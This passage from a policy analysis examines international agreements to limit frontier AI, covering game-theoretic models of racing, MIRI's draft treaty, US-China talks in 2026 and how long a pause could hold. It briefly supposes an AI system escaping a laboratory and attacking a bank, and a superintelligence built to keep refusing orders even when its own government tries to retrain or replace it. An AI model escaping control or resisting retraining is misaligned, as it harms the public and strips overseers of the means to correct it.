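where *W* is the value of winning, *d* is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, *p* is the state's chance of winning if it doesn't, and *A* is the value of the agreement.

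Aarne and Petrie treat 1.5 as a reasonable figure for *W*, the value of winning when a safe balance is worth 1. If a leader has an 80% chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, so the leader stays out. If the risk is 20%, racing is worth only 0.96, so the leader joins, as it would at any risk above one in six.

The follower can also make the leader more willing to join by offering better terms, such as accepting a lower cap than the leader's or giving way on trade. At a risk of 10%, the leader would join an agreement worth 1.1 to it. If the follower loses as much from the concession as the leader gains, the follower still gets 0.9, which is more than the 0.27 it can expect from the race with a 20% chance of winning.

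| Risk of catastrophe | Leader's chance of winning | Value of racing | Value of the agreement | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.08 | 1 | Stays out |
| 20% | 80% | 0.96 | 1 | Joins |
| 10% | 80% | 1.08 | 1.1 | Joins |
| 10% | 70% | 0.95 | 1 | Joins |
| 20% | 90% | 1.08 | 1 | Stays out |

Concessions can't always make both states prefer an agreement to a race. An equal agreement is worth 2 to the two states together, and a race is worth *W* × (1 − *d*). If winning is worth 3 (*W*) and the risk is 10% (*d*), the race is worth 2.7, so no division of the agreement's benefits would satisfy both. Whether concessions can work therefore depends on the states' ambitions as well as the risk they see in racing. Aarne and Petrie think *W* could be anywhere between 2 and 10 for a state that values territory and resources in proportion to their amount, and near 1 for a state that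 mostly wants to keep what it has.

The results also depend on treating defeat and catastrophe as equally bad, which the two researchers admit is unrealistic. If the leader would rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe, and values defeat at 0.3, racing at a 20% risk is worth 1.008, and the leader narrowly chooses to stay out. If it instead values defeat at 0 and extinction at −2, racing at a 10% risk is worth only 0.88, and it joins.

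Aarne and Petrie also mistakenly write that cooperation is stable whatever the odds of winning once the risk exceeds 1/*W*. Their own inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*W*. If *W* is 3, a risk of 40% exceeds 1/*W*, but a leader with an 80% chance of winning would still get 1.44 from racing, compared with 1 from cooperating. The error doesn't affect the worked cases above.

### What a smaller state can change

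A middle power isn't one of the two players in this model, but it can influence the numbers they use. Its testing institute could find evidence of danger that both leading states believe, which would raise *d*, though honest testing could also lower it. It could raise *A* by reserving access to its market or its research for states that join. A leading state could accept either offer without losing face.

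The chance of winning is harder to influence and probably matters more. If the makers of chips and chip-making machines cut the leader's chance from 80% to 70%, the leader would join even at a risk of 10%. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that export controls were for the Netherlands to decide and opposed an American bill to restrict sales of advanced chip-making equipment to China, according to Elbalad News, an Arabic-language site relaying the South China Morning Post. Dutch exports could shift the odds between the two leading states, though the article describes no attempt to use them to bargain for restraint on frontier AI.

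Using that leverage has a drawback, because weakening one leading state helps the other. If the American chance of winning fell far enough, China would become the leader and have a reason to refuse an agreement. In the model, an agreement is easiest when each side has an even chance of winning, because racing is then worth only 0.68 to each at a risk of 10%. But the model holds the risk fixed, and two evenly matched rivals might be less careful about safety than a leader who felt secure.

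### An agreement led by Washington and Beijing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants the two leading states to form the coalition themselves. Its staff believe that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would stop progress towards such systems, possibly for decades, while leaving existing AI in use.

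An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Other states with great power or particular leverage over AI might join later. The council is meant to stay small because each extra member whose consent is needed makes the rules harder to change. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks. In an emergency, it could also tighten a limit immediately for 30 days, unless the council objected.

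The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The threshold for the ban would be a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The treaty would have banned the training of DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 Chinese model that took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

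The treaty would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a laboratory trying to break the ban would need a much larger and more visible site. Because better algorithms get more out of the same chips, the treaty would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect.

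Scher and colleagues expect most other states to follow the United States and China. Members would get security benefits and access to computing power for permitted uses. Reluctant countries would face pressure, including sanctions if necessary. In a separate post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team also suggests technical help and cost-sharing for poorer members, and bans on importing AI services from countries that stay out.

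The team argues that the agreement could work even if some countries never joined. American firms design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them in a couple of plants that depend on ASML's machines. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could therefore deny new chips to everyone else, and the chips outsiders already had would wear out or become obsolete.

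Outsiders could not rent the coalition's chips for banned research, because inspectors would check what remote customers did with them. Members would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or equip such research anywhere. If a country still came close to superintelligence, the coalition would move from sanctions to cyber attacks and then to seizing or disabling that country's hardware.

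The team acknowledges that a member might hide its research in a country outside the agreement. A few experts who emigrated could greatly help a foreign programme, and outsiders might find algorithms that need far fewer chips. Companies in member states would also complain about competitors that had no safety rules to follow, and monitoring these outsiders would cost money.

### Where the proposal is weakest

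All these inducements are for countries other than the United States and China, the two that matter most. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections might expose secrets and that industry and financial markets would suffer. They also say the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

The drafters answer that the risk makes up for all of it. A leading state with an 80% chance of winning would join if it thought a race had a 90% chance of ending in catastrophe, unless it valued victory more than 12.5 times as much as the agreement. But the drafters also argue that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and at 10% the leading state in the basic model stays out. It would join only if it considered extinction much worse than defeat. Many people do, but a government that thinks mainly about its rival may not.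 The proposal therefore depends on persuading both governments of the danger, which voting rules and inspections cannot do.

The precedents are mixed as well. The MIRI team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how other countries can deal with a state that seeks a forbidden technology, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. One such failure is tolerable in nuclear policy because deterrence can contain a small arsenal. The team itself says a single unaligned superintelligence would be worse than nuclear war, so the coalition could not tolerate even one failure. Frontier AI needs more specialised hardware than a bomb does, which should make it easier to stop early. However, a threat to seize hardware from a country that already had nuclear weapons would be hard to believe.

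Aarne and Petrie raise a different worry about agreements that rely on checking alone. Members would keep large numbers of working chips, which they could use for banned training as soon as the agreement collapsed. The race that followed might be faster than the one the agreement had stopped. Aarne and Petrie note that this danger could also discourage cheating. Chips that were physically unable to run banned training would stop members from switching to it quickly, but a state that found a way around the controls would have a bigger advantage over rivals who were still bound by them. MIRI's plan starts with inspectors and would move towards controls on the chips, so it might face both problems at different times.

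A council of two would also ask other countries to obey rules they had no part in making. Gruber's argument implies that most would join anyway, because the United States and China could go ahead without them. The drafters accept that the agreement creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but argue that the present course creates more.

### Helping the United States in exchange for guarantees

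Forethought, a research organisation, published almost the opposite advice for democracies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Its author expects American companies to develop superintelligence, which could give the United States nearly all of the world's economic output. But the author thinks China has a real chance of developing it first, and of winning the industrial race that follows. The author therefore argues that Washington needs its allies' chips, money and diplomatic support, and that the allies should provide them in return for lasting access to frontier AI and new military technology.

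Middle powers would first try to stay useful. They would ask for the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. To secure both, they could host data centres, buy shares in AI companies and use so much AI that cutting them off would hurt the sellers. They would also build factories, robots and batteries, on the theory that AI creates little wealth without these and that most of them are outside the United States.

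If the United States pulled ahead anyway, middle powers would ask it to pause and to design its superintelligence to refuse any order to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. These terms would not limit how rich the United States could become.

This plan has the advantage of not needing Chinese consent. It also calls for American companies to sell to more customers, which they want to do. A government might reasonably choose this plan if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is small and an American victory is likely.

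Allies' help to the leader works against a joint limit on AI, though. In the table, a leader with an 80% chance of winning joins when the risk is 20%. If its allies' help raises that chance to 90%, racing is worth 1.08 and the leader stays out. A middle power that sends the United States everything it needs to win, without asking for restraint in return, makes a cap on training less attractive to the government whose consent is most needed.

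### Whether the guarantees could be enforced

Promises of access are the easiest to enforce, because both sides lose in the near term if either breaks them. But they last only as long as the United States needs its allies, and Washington has already reconsidered one such favour, South Korea's chip waivers. Owning shares in an American AI company would give allies little protection, since shareholders can't make a company break an export control.

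Hosting data centres may not be an option for much longer. On 20 November 2026 President Trump said the government would bar American companies from building them abroad and announced penalties for those that try, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The main threat in Forethought's plan is that middle powers would turn to China if Washington refused them. The plan acknowledges that selling chips and chip-making machines to China instead of the United States is far outside what governments would now consider. Many of these countries also depend on American troops. For the threat to work, Beijing would have to offer models nearly as good as American ones and treat its new partners better than Washington had. A reader of the plan asked whether the middle powers would stay together or make separate deals with the United States, and separate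 deals would weaken the threat further.

Forethought also suggests a stronger guarantee, borrowed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Allies would hold "kill switches" that could destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. The guarantee wouldn't rely on American goodwill, but an American president would have to agree to give foreign governments the power to destroy the country's most valuable infrastructure. An ally that used the switch would be attacking a nuclear-armed state, and by then the United States might have AI that could disable the switch first.

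A superintelligence that refused to attack other countries would be the most complete guarantee and the hardest to verify. It would have to keep refusing even if the United States tried to retrain it, replace it, change the law or send soldiers to its data centres. The author compares verifying this to predicting "who would win this civil war", and concedes that Americans might think it insane to hand over so much power permanently.

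Each guarantee weakens as the American lead grows, which is when allies would need it most. Middle powers would do better to ask early for benefits that Washington can't take back, such as factories and computing power on their own soil. These would preserve some bargaining power for longer, though they would not protect a country from a hostile superintelligence.

### The American-Chinese channel of 2026

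The United States and China have begun to deal with each other directly. In 2024 Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little followed, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Xi and Trump agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep the most capable models away from non-state actors.

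China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then visited Washington, where the two presidents agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Chinese announcement in Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The American government, however, treated the November meeting as the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

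The presidents left most of the details open. InfoCom reported that the White House announcement gave no date for the channel to start. The announcement also didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. An AI system that escapes from a Chinese laboratory and attacks an American bank would presumably count. It is less clear whether a company's failed test or a flaw that had not yet caused harm would count.

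On 10 November Bessent said that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI). As quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's official account says Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, which is close to Bessent's version but doesn't mention military operations.

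The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details or date. Still, this was a change from September, when he had been reluctant to add any guardrails that might threaten the American lead.

UDN reported that both governments had confirmed the dialogue for 27 November and that their teams were working on the agenda and the list of participants. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place that day, and neither government appears to have announced an outcome. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

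None of this required either state to slow down. An incident channel lowers the risk of a misunderstanding without changing either state's chance of winning, so the state in the lead can accept one even when it would refuse a cap. The United States was also trying to improve its own chances, as a state does when it still thinks racing is worth more than an agreement. In the week of the Shenzhen summit it tightened checks on chip exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

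The dialogue between the United States and China also leaves practical gaps that other states could fill. The signatories of the Paris Call have promised to improve the reporting of serious incidents. If they produced a workable definition of a serious incident, the United States and China could use it without joining any agreement. China's foreign ministry has called the dialogue an important pathway for global governance and wants the UN to have a central role, so Beijing, at least, might welcome a text that other states could share.

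### Why the United States stayed out of Kyoto

Getting a leading state to negotiate, or even to sign, may not be enough. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. For *Why the United States did not become a party*, Hovi, Sprinz and Bang (2010) asked 26 people who had taken part in the climate negotiations or observed them closely why this happened. Nine were German, eight Norwegian and nine American.

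American absence from the Kyoto Protocol is a puzzle for Putnam's two-level theory, which predicts that negotiators will only consider deals that can pass at home. Five months before the Kyoto meeting, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution that opposed signing any protocol that would seriously harm the American economy, or that required rich countries to cut emissions without scheduled commitments from developing countries in the same period. The final text didn't meet those terms, so it had almost no chance of winning the two-thirds Senate majority needed for ratification.

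The explanation with the most support among the interviewees was also the most disputed. According to this explanation, President Clinton's administration had already given up on winning Senate approval and wanted a treaty that would make it look climate-friendly. The American delegation had insisted on a target no lower than the country's 1990 emissions until Vice President Al Gore arrived and told it to be more flexible. One American interviewee said that Clinton never considered sending the treaty to the Senate.

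Other evidence suggests that the administration hadn't given up entirely. After Kyoto it tried to persuade developing countries to accept voluntary targets. In 1998 it signed the protocol within 24 hours of Argentina's promise to accept one. Some American interviewees said the White House had hoped that enough such promises would win over senators.

Many interviewees thought other delegations had misjudged the Senate. Europeans assumed a determined president could push the treaty through, or suspected that the Americans were using the resolution to win concessions. Fewer interviewees agreed that Europe had preferred a strict treaty without the United States to a weak one with it. Europe had conceded a great deal on emissions trading, which would have made little sense if it didn't care whether the Americans joined.

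The interviewees were recalling the event about ten years later, and the researchers interviewed nobody from a developing country. But they let people give their own explanations before reading out the three prepared ones, which makes it less likely that the researchers suggested the answers.

The most useful lesson for AI comes from the Senate's resolution, which objected to a treaty that would bind the United States but not China. An AI treaty that did the same would probably meet the same resistance, which favours bringing the two leading states in together. Negotiators should also find out which domestic vote an American promise needs, and hold back their most valuable concessions until after that vote. The understanding reached in Shenzhen needed no vote, but that also makes it easy for a later president to drop.

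Kyoto's drafters made sure the treaty could take effect without the United States. It required ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon emissions in 1990, and Europe worked hard to bring in Russia after the Americans withdrew. An AI treaty that required members to hold 55% of the world's computing power could not take effect without the United States, which alone has well over half.

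## How long an agreement stays possible

A treaty that needs American ratification could take years to conclude, while AI keeps advancing. Waiting lets governments learn more about the danger, and they may find cheaper ways to check on each other. But by the time they sign, a different state may be in the lead, or a state that cheats may be able to win sooner.

An economic model from November 2026 estimates how long a pause in AI development would hold once signed. Past treaties are a better guide to how long governments can delay signing, since the model offers only indirect evidence on that question.

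### What changes while governments wait

Verification may become cheaper and less intrusive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that most methods needed years of research before they could be used. One of the more promising is the kind of security processor that Aarne and Petrie describe. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test a version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. States that signed before then would have to rely on inspectors and cameras. Researchers from both leading states are working on verification together, and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explores how far the two governments could cooperate on it.

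Scher and Thiergart warn that work on some of these tools needs to start early, so a government that waits without funding the research gains little.

Other parts of verification get harder. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After a year's delay, their draft treaty would have to lower its limit on unmonitored chips from 16 H100s to about five to give the same protection, and after two years to fewer than two. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that as fewer chips are needed for a violation, finding hidden chips becomes impossible first, while inspectors could still monitor known chips and track new ones.

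Each side may also expect to bargain from a stronger position later. In September President Trump said the United States led China by "at least a year" and would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He added that a leader doesn't "open it up", as inspections would require. Most published comparisons put the lead below a year. If American officials expect the lead to last and Chinese officials expect to close it, one side is wrong, but both will prefer to wait.

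### How a follower catches up

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival states, a leader and a follower six months behind. The model starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from the first point to the second.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

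Suppose the follower is 30 units behind. Its own research adds 1 unit a month and diffusion closes 13% of the gap, or 3.9 units in the first month. At that speed it would cover the distance in about six months. But if the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it. Once the gap is down to 15 units, diffusion adds only about 2 units a month. The time the follower needs to draw level is

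*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*

where *G* is the gap, *a* is the follower's own research speed and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. With these numbers *T* is about 12 months, twice the lag.

Gan's full model, in which research speeds up as AI improves, also gives 12 months, because Gan fitted it to a judgement by the AI Futures Project. In this model, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share, which follows from the assumed lag and catch-up time.

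The leader could therefore pause alone for up to 12 months without losing its lead. A joint pause could last longer, because the follower would pause too.

### Why the response window shrinks

The response window is the time a state has to react after a rival secretly breaks an agreement, before the rival's gain becomes decisive. Gan defines the leader's window as the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. Monitors have to detect the cheating within that window.

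The pause stops research on more capable AI, but both states keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Because of diminishing returns, research capacity doubles only once a year. After a year's pause the follower is still just as far behind, but a secret programme would start with twice the research capacity. It would catch up in 8.6 months instead of 12, and after two years in 5.7. (The time doesn't halve each year because diffusion, which doesn't depend on the follower's chips, still does part of the work.)

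A fixed inspection standard can therefore become useless. Inspectors who need ten months to find a secret programme would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

Gan takes the growth of computing power as given. If that growth stopped, the window in the model would stop shrinking, so a treaty that also froze the supply of new chips could last longer. But chipmakers and their customers would lose much more under it.

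### How much monitoring is enough

Gan gives both states the same invented payoffs. Each gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1 if both race. A state that advances secretly gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, and the rival gets 0.6. If monitors catch the cheating in time, the rival restarts and both get 1.

Successful cheating therefore brings a state 0.7 more than keeping the pause, and cheating that monitors catch brings it 1.5 less. The two options are equally attractive when the chance of being caught is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. With a response window of *w* months, monitoring deters cheating if

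*m* ≥ 0.383 / *w*

where *m* is the average number of times a month that monitors would detect a cheat. A window half as long therefore requires twice as much monitoring.

Each state will also spend at most 1.5 on monitoring, because keeping the pause is worth 1.5 more to it than racing. Gan sets the cost to each state at 27 × *m*.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the pause after that cost | Better than racing (1)? |
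|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

Eighteen point nine months into the pause, the window has shrunk to 6.89 months and the cost reaches 1.5. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both states would rather race than pay them.

This amount of monitoring removes the motive to cheat, but if a rival cheated anyway, its secret programme would still succeed 68% of the time. Enough monitoring to reduce that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would lower each state's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause. A government that suspects its rival of miscalculating, or of wanting victory more than these payoffs imply, would have good reason to demand monitoring that neither side would be willing to provide.

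### What would make the pause last longer

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both states do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader could also win faster by cheating as its computing power grows | 12.4 |
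| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer without making cheating more rewarding. In the example, it raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6, so states are less tempted to cheat and are willing to spend more on monitoring. A window of 5.4 months is then enough.

Gan's example assumes a 36-month pause and ends at month 31.8, because after that the leader would restart on schedule before a secret programme could catch up.

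When monitoring costs twice as much, even the 12-month window at the start is too short, because each state would have to pay 1.72 to gain 1.5.

Even when a pause can hold, it may not, because mutual racing is an equilibrium in every version of the game. If each state expects the other to advance, its best choice is to advance too, whatever they have signed. A treaty would therefore have to give each government reason to expect the other to comply.

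### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan describes the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrative and says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control. Choosing different numbers changes the dates a great deal. The payoffs assume a 10% risk of catastrophe if both states pause and 40% if both race. In Gan's simulation of the same scenario, those risks are 2.3% for a full 36-month pause and 80% for a race.

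With the simulated risks, a race is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather stay paused than restart if the follower cheats. Its threat to restart therefore isn't believable, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is survivable enough for the threat to work, and the pause can hold until month 10.4. In a milder scenario with a 28% risk from racing, states gain so little from a pause that it can hold only until month 0.1 at the baseline monitoring cost.

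The low simulated risk for a pause also depends on the assumption that the first state to finish development ends the danger from the second. Without that assumption, a 24-month pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe instead of 7%, because the second state also finishes its own development.

Gan also assumes that the follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the paused leader. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final stage first. The dates therefore matter only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a state could use it to disable its rival's programme.

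Monitoring costs in the model include only resources such as inspectors and equipment. Adding the risk of exposing secrets would shorten the pause.

The direction of Gan's result is more reliable than any specific date. In every variation that gives the states some time to respond, they have less time after two years. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China, from 2035 to 2040. Its designers would need to explain how they would keep an agreement possible for that long.

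### What the model implies about signing late

The months in Gan's tables are counted from the start of a pause, so the 18.9 months is not how long governments have left to sign. While both states are still racing, growing computing power speeds up the leader as well as the follower.

The model shows which changes would make a late agreement harder to start. In a version without diffusion, the window at the start of a pause depends only on how many months the follower trails the leader and on their relative research capacity. At the baseline monitoring cost, a follower with a quarter of the leader's computing power must trail by at least 4.9 months for an agreement to start. The minimum rises to 7.3 months with half the leader's computing power and 11.6 months with equal computing power.

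China trails the United States by roughly three to nine months and has perhaps a fifth to a seventh as much computing power, but the thresholds depend too much on invented payoffs to show whether a pause between the two would work today. They do suggest that delay is risky if China acquires chips faster than American companies extend their lead.

Cheaper verification can keep an agreement possible for longer. At half the baseline monitoring cost, a pause could start even if the follower matched the leader's computing power and trailed by six months. Waiting therefore helps if monitoring costs fall faster than the response window shrinks, but nobody has good forecasts of either.

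### Leicht's case for acting after the shock

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that agreements made before a technology's power is visible tend to fail, however well designed they are. After the First World War, the victors kept competing to build warships for four years, at great cost. Reasoned argument didn't stop them. They signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922, once Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships.

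Leicht expects governments to keep changing their minds about AI while they negotiate. A negotiation that starts with officials discussing deepfakes or copyright may end with heads of government discussing weapons, and those leaders have little reason to respect the officials' compromises. The EU's AI Act began as technical product regulation and nearly failed when AI became a major political subject.

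Leicht therefore recommends preparing for narrow agreements in response to particular shocks, such as a large cyber attack. The model is the 2015 deal to limit Iran's nuclear programme. It addressed one danger from one country and won Chinese and Russian support, though Leicht concedes that the deal didn't last.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026). The Chernobyl disaster led to agreement on nuclear safety, and the 2008 financial crisis led to new international banking rules. But they warn that crises often produce bad rules, and that responses work best when institutions and technical expertise already exist. Like Leicht, they want governments to prepare draft agreements in advance. Because they studied crises, their cases can't show how often states reach agreement without a crisis.

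The ozone treaties are a partial counterexample. In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them mainly to research, before they were certain enough to limit any chemical. The Montreal Protocol added limits two years later. A weak early agreement can evidently prepare the way for a strict one, though ozone-destroying chemicals were easier to replace than frontier AI would be.

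The naval treaty is also an imperfect guide. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so a state that discovered cheating had time to respond. In Gan's example, a state has only months. Naval powers could also wait to negotiate until the race had exhausted them, because another year of racing did not risk giving one side a permanent victory.

### Why later may be too late

Leicht admits that if governments wait until everyone sees the danger clearly, they "might very well be way too late". Scher and colleagues base much of their case for early limits on this risk. Developers have no reliable way to predict when a system will become dangerous, and progress can come in sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that one innovation, the transformer design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

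Once someone has trained a dangerous model, limits on training are no longer enough. Governments would also have to control who runs it, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. A shock that persuades them to act might therefore come too late for the simplest agreement, one that only limits training.

Scher and colleagues offer a compromise in which states begin with transparency and confidence-building and add limits as political support grows. This gives governments something to sign now and lets inspectors gain experience before they have to enforce a cap. But the early stages don't stop algorithms from improving or chips from spreading.

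Governments could also pause at home first and negotiate afterwards. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht gives this possibility as a reason to oppose a pause. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt American data centre construction. Leicht thinks politicians would pass a national measure before an election and leave the treaty, the slowest and hardest part, for later. Any country that refused to join could then attract the displaced industry.

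Estimates suggest that the United States could pause only briefly while waiting for a treaty. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and Gan's example gives 12 months because diffusion fades. Either is very little time to negotiate a treaty, let alone get it through the Senate.

### Making an early signature easier to leave

Governments might sign earlier if they knew how they could leave. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined the exit terms of earlier arms and environmental treaties and proposed exit terms for a cap on the computing power used in training. Most of the earlier terms covered withdrawal by a state, and none of the treaties set conditions for ending its limits once it had succeeded.

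Finke's agreement would last five years. In that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could also leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre had taken that long, so members would have time to react if an outsider started to catch up.

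These terms don't require governments to agree now on when AI will be safe enough, and they limit what a state loses if its view of the danger changes. A shorter duration also gives states less to gain from holding out for a better deal.

Cedar's choice about the testing rule shows how valuable an exit can be. As before, Cedar is equally likely to gain 0.5 points a year from the rule or lose 2.3, depending on how well testing works. Suppose trials will show how well it works in a year, and the rule would last ten years without an exit.

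- If Cedar signs with no way out, it loses 9 points on average.
- If it signs but can leave after the trials, it loses 0.9 points in the first year and then stays only if testing works. Over the next nine years that is worth 2.25 points on average, for a total gain of 1.35.
- If it waits for the trials, it gains 2.25 points, provided the others still let it join on the same terms.

Cedar should wait if it is sure it will get another chance to sign, even if it could sign now and leave later. If it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the offer will disappear, it should sign now and keep the right to leave.

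Easy exits also weaken an agreement. Companies that expect the cap to expire can stockpile chips and prepare large training runs for the day it ends. The United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice. It also left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, which had a withdrawal clause for extraordinary events much like the one Finke recommends. Finke would omit the clause if no outside country could realistically reach the frontier.

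An open withdrawal is still less dangerous than secret cheating because the other members learn of it immediately and can prepare during the notice period. In Gan's example, the follower would need 5.7 months to catch up even after a two-year pause, so a leader given four months' notice could restart well before then.

Finke's five-year term fits less well with Gan's results, because the pause in the basic example stops being worthwhile after about a year and a half. Negotiators could keep the five-year term but schedule a yearly review, at which members would shorten the deadline for detecting cheating or move the restart earlier. They would have to settle the rules for these changes before signing, because a state that benefits from a shorter window has no reason to agree to them later.
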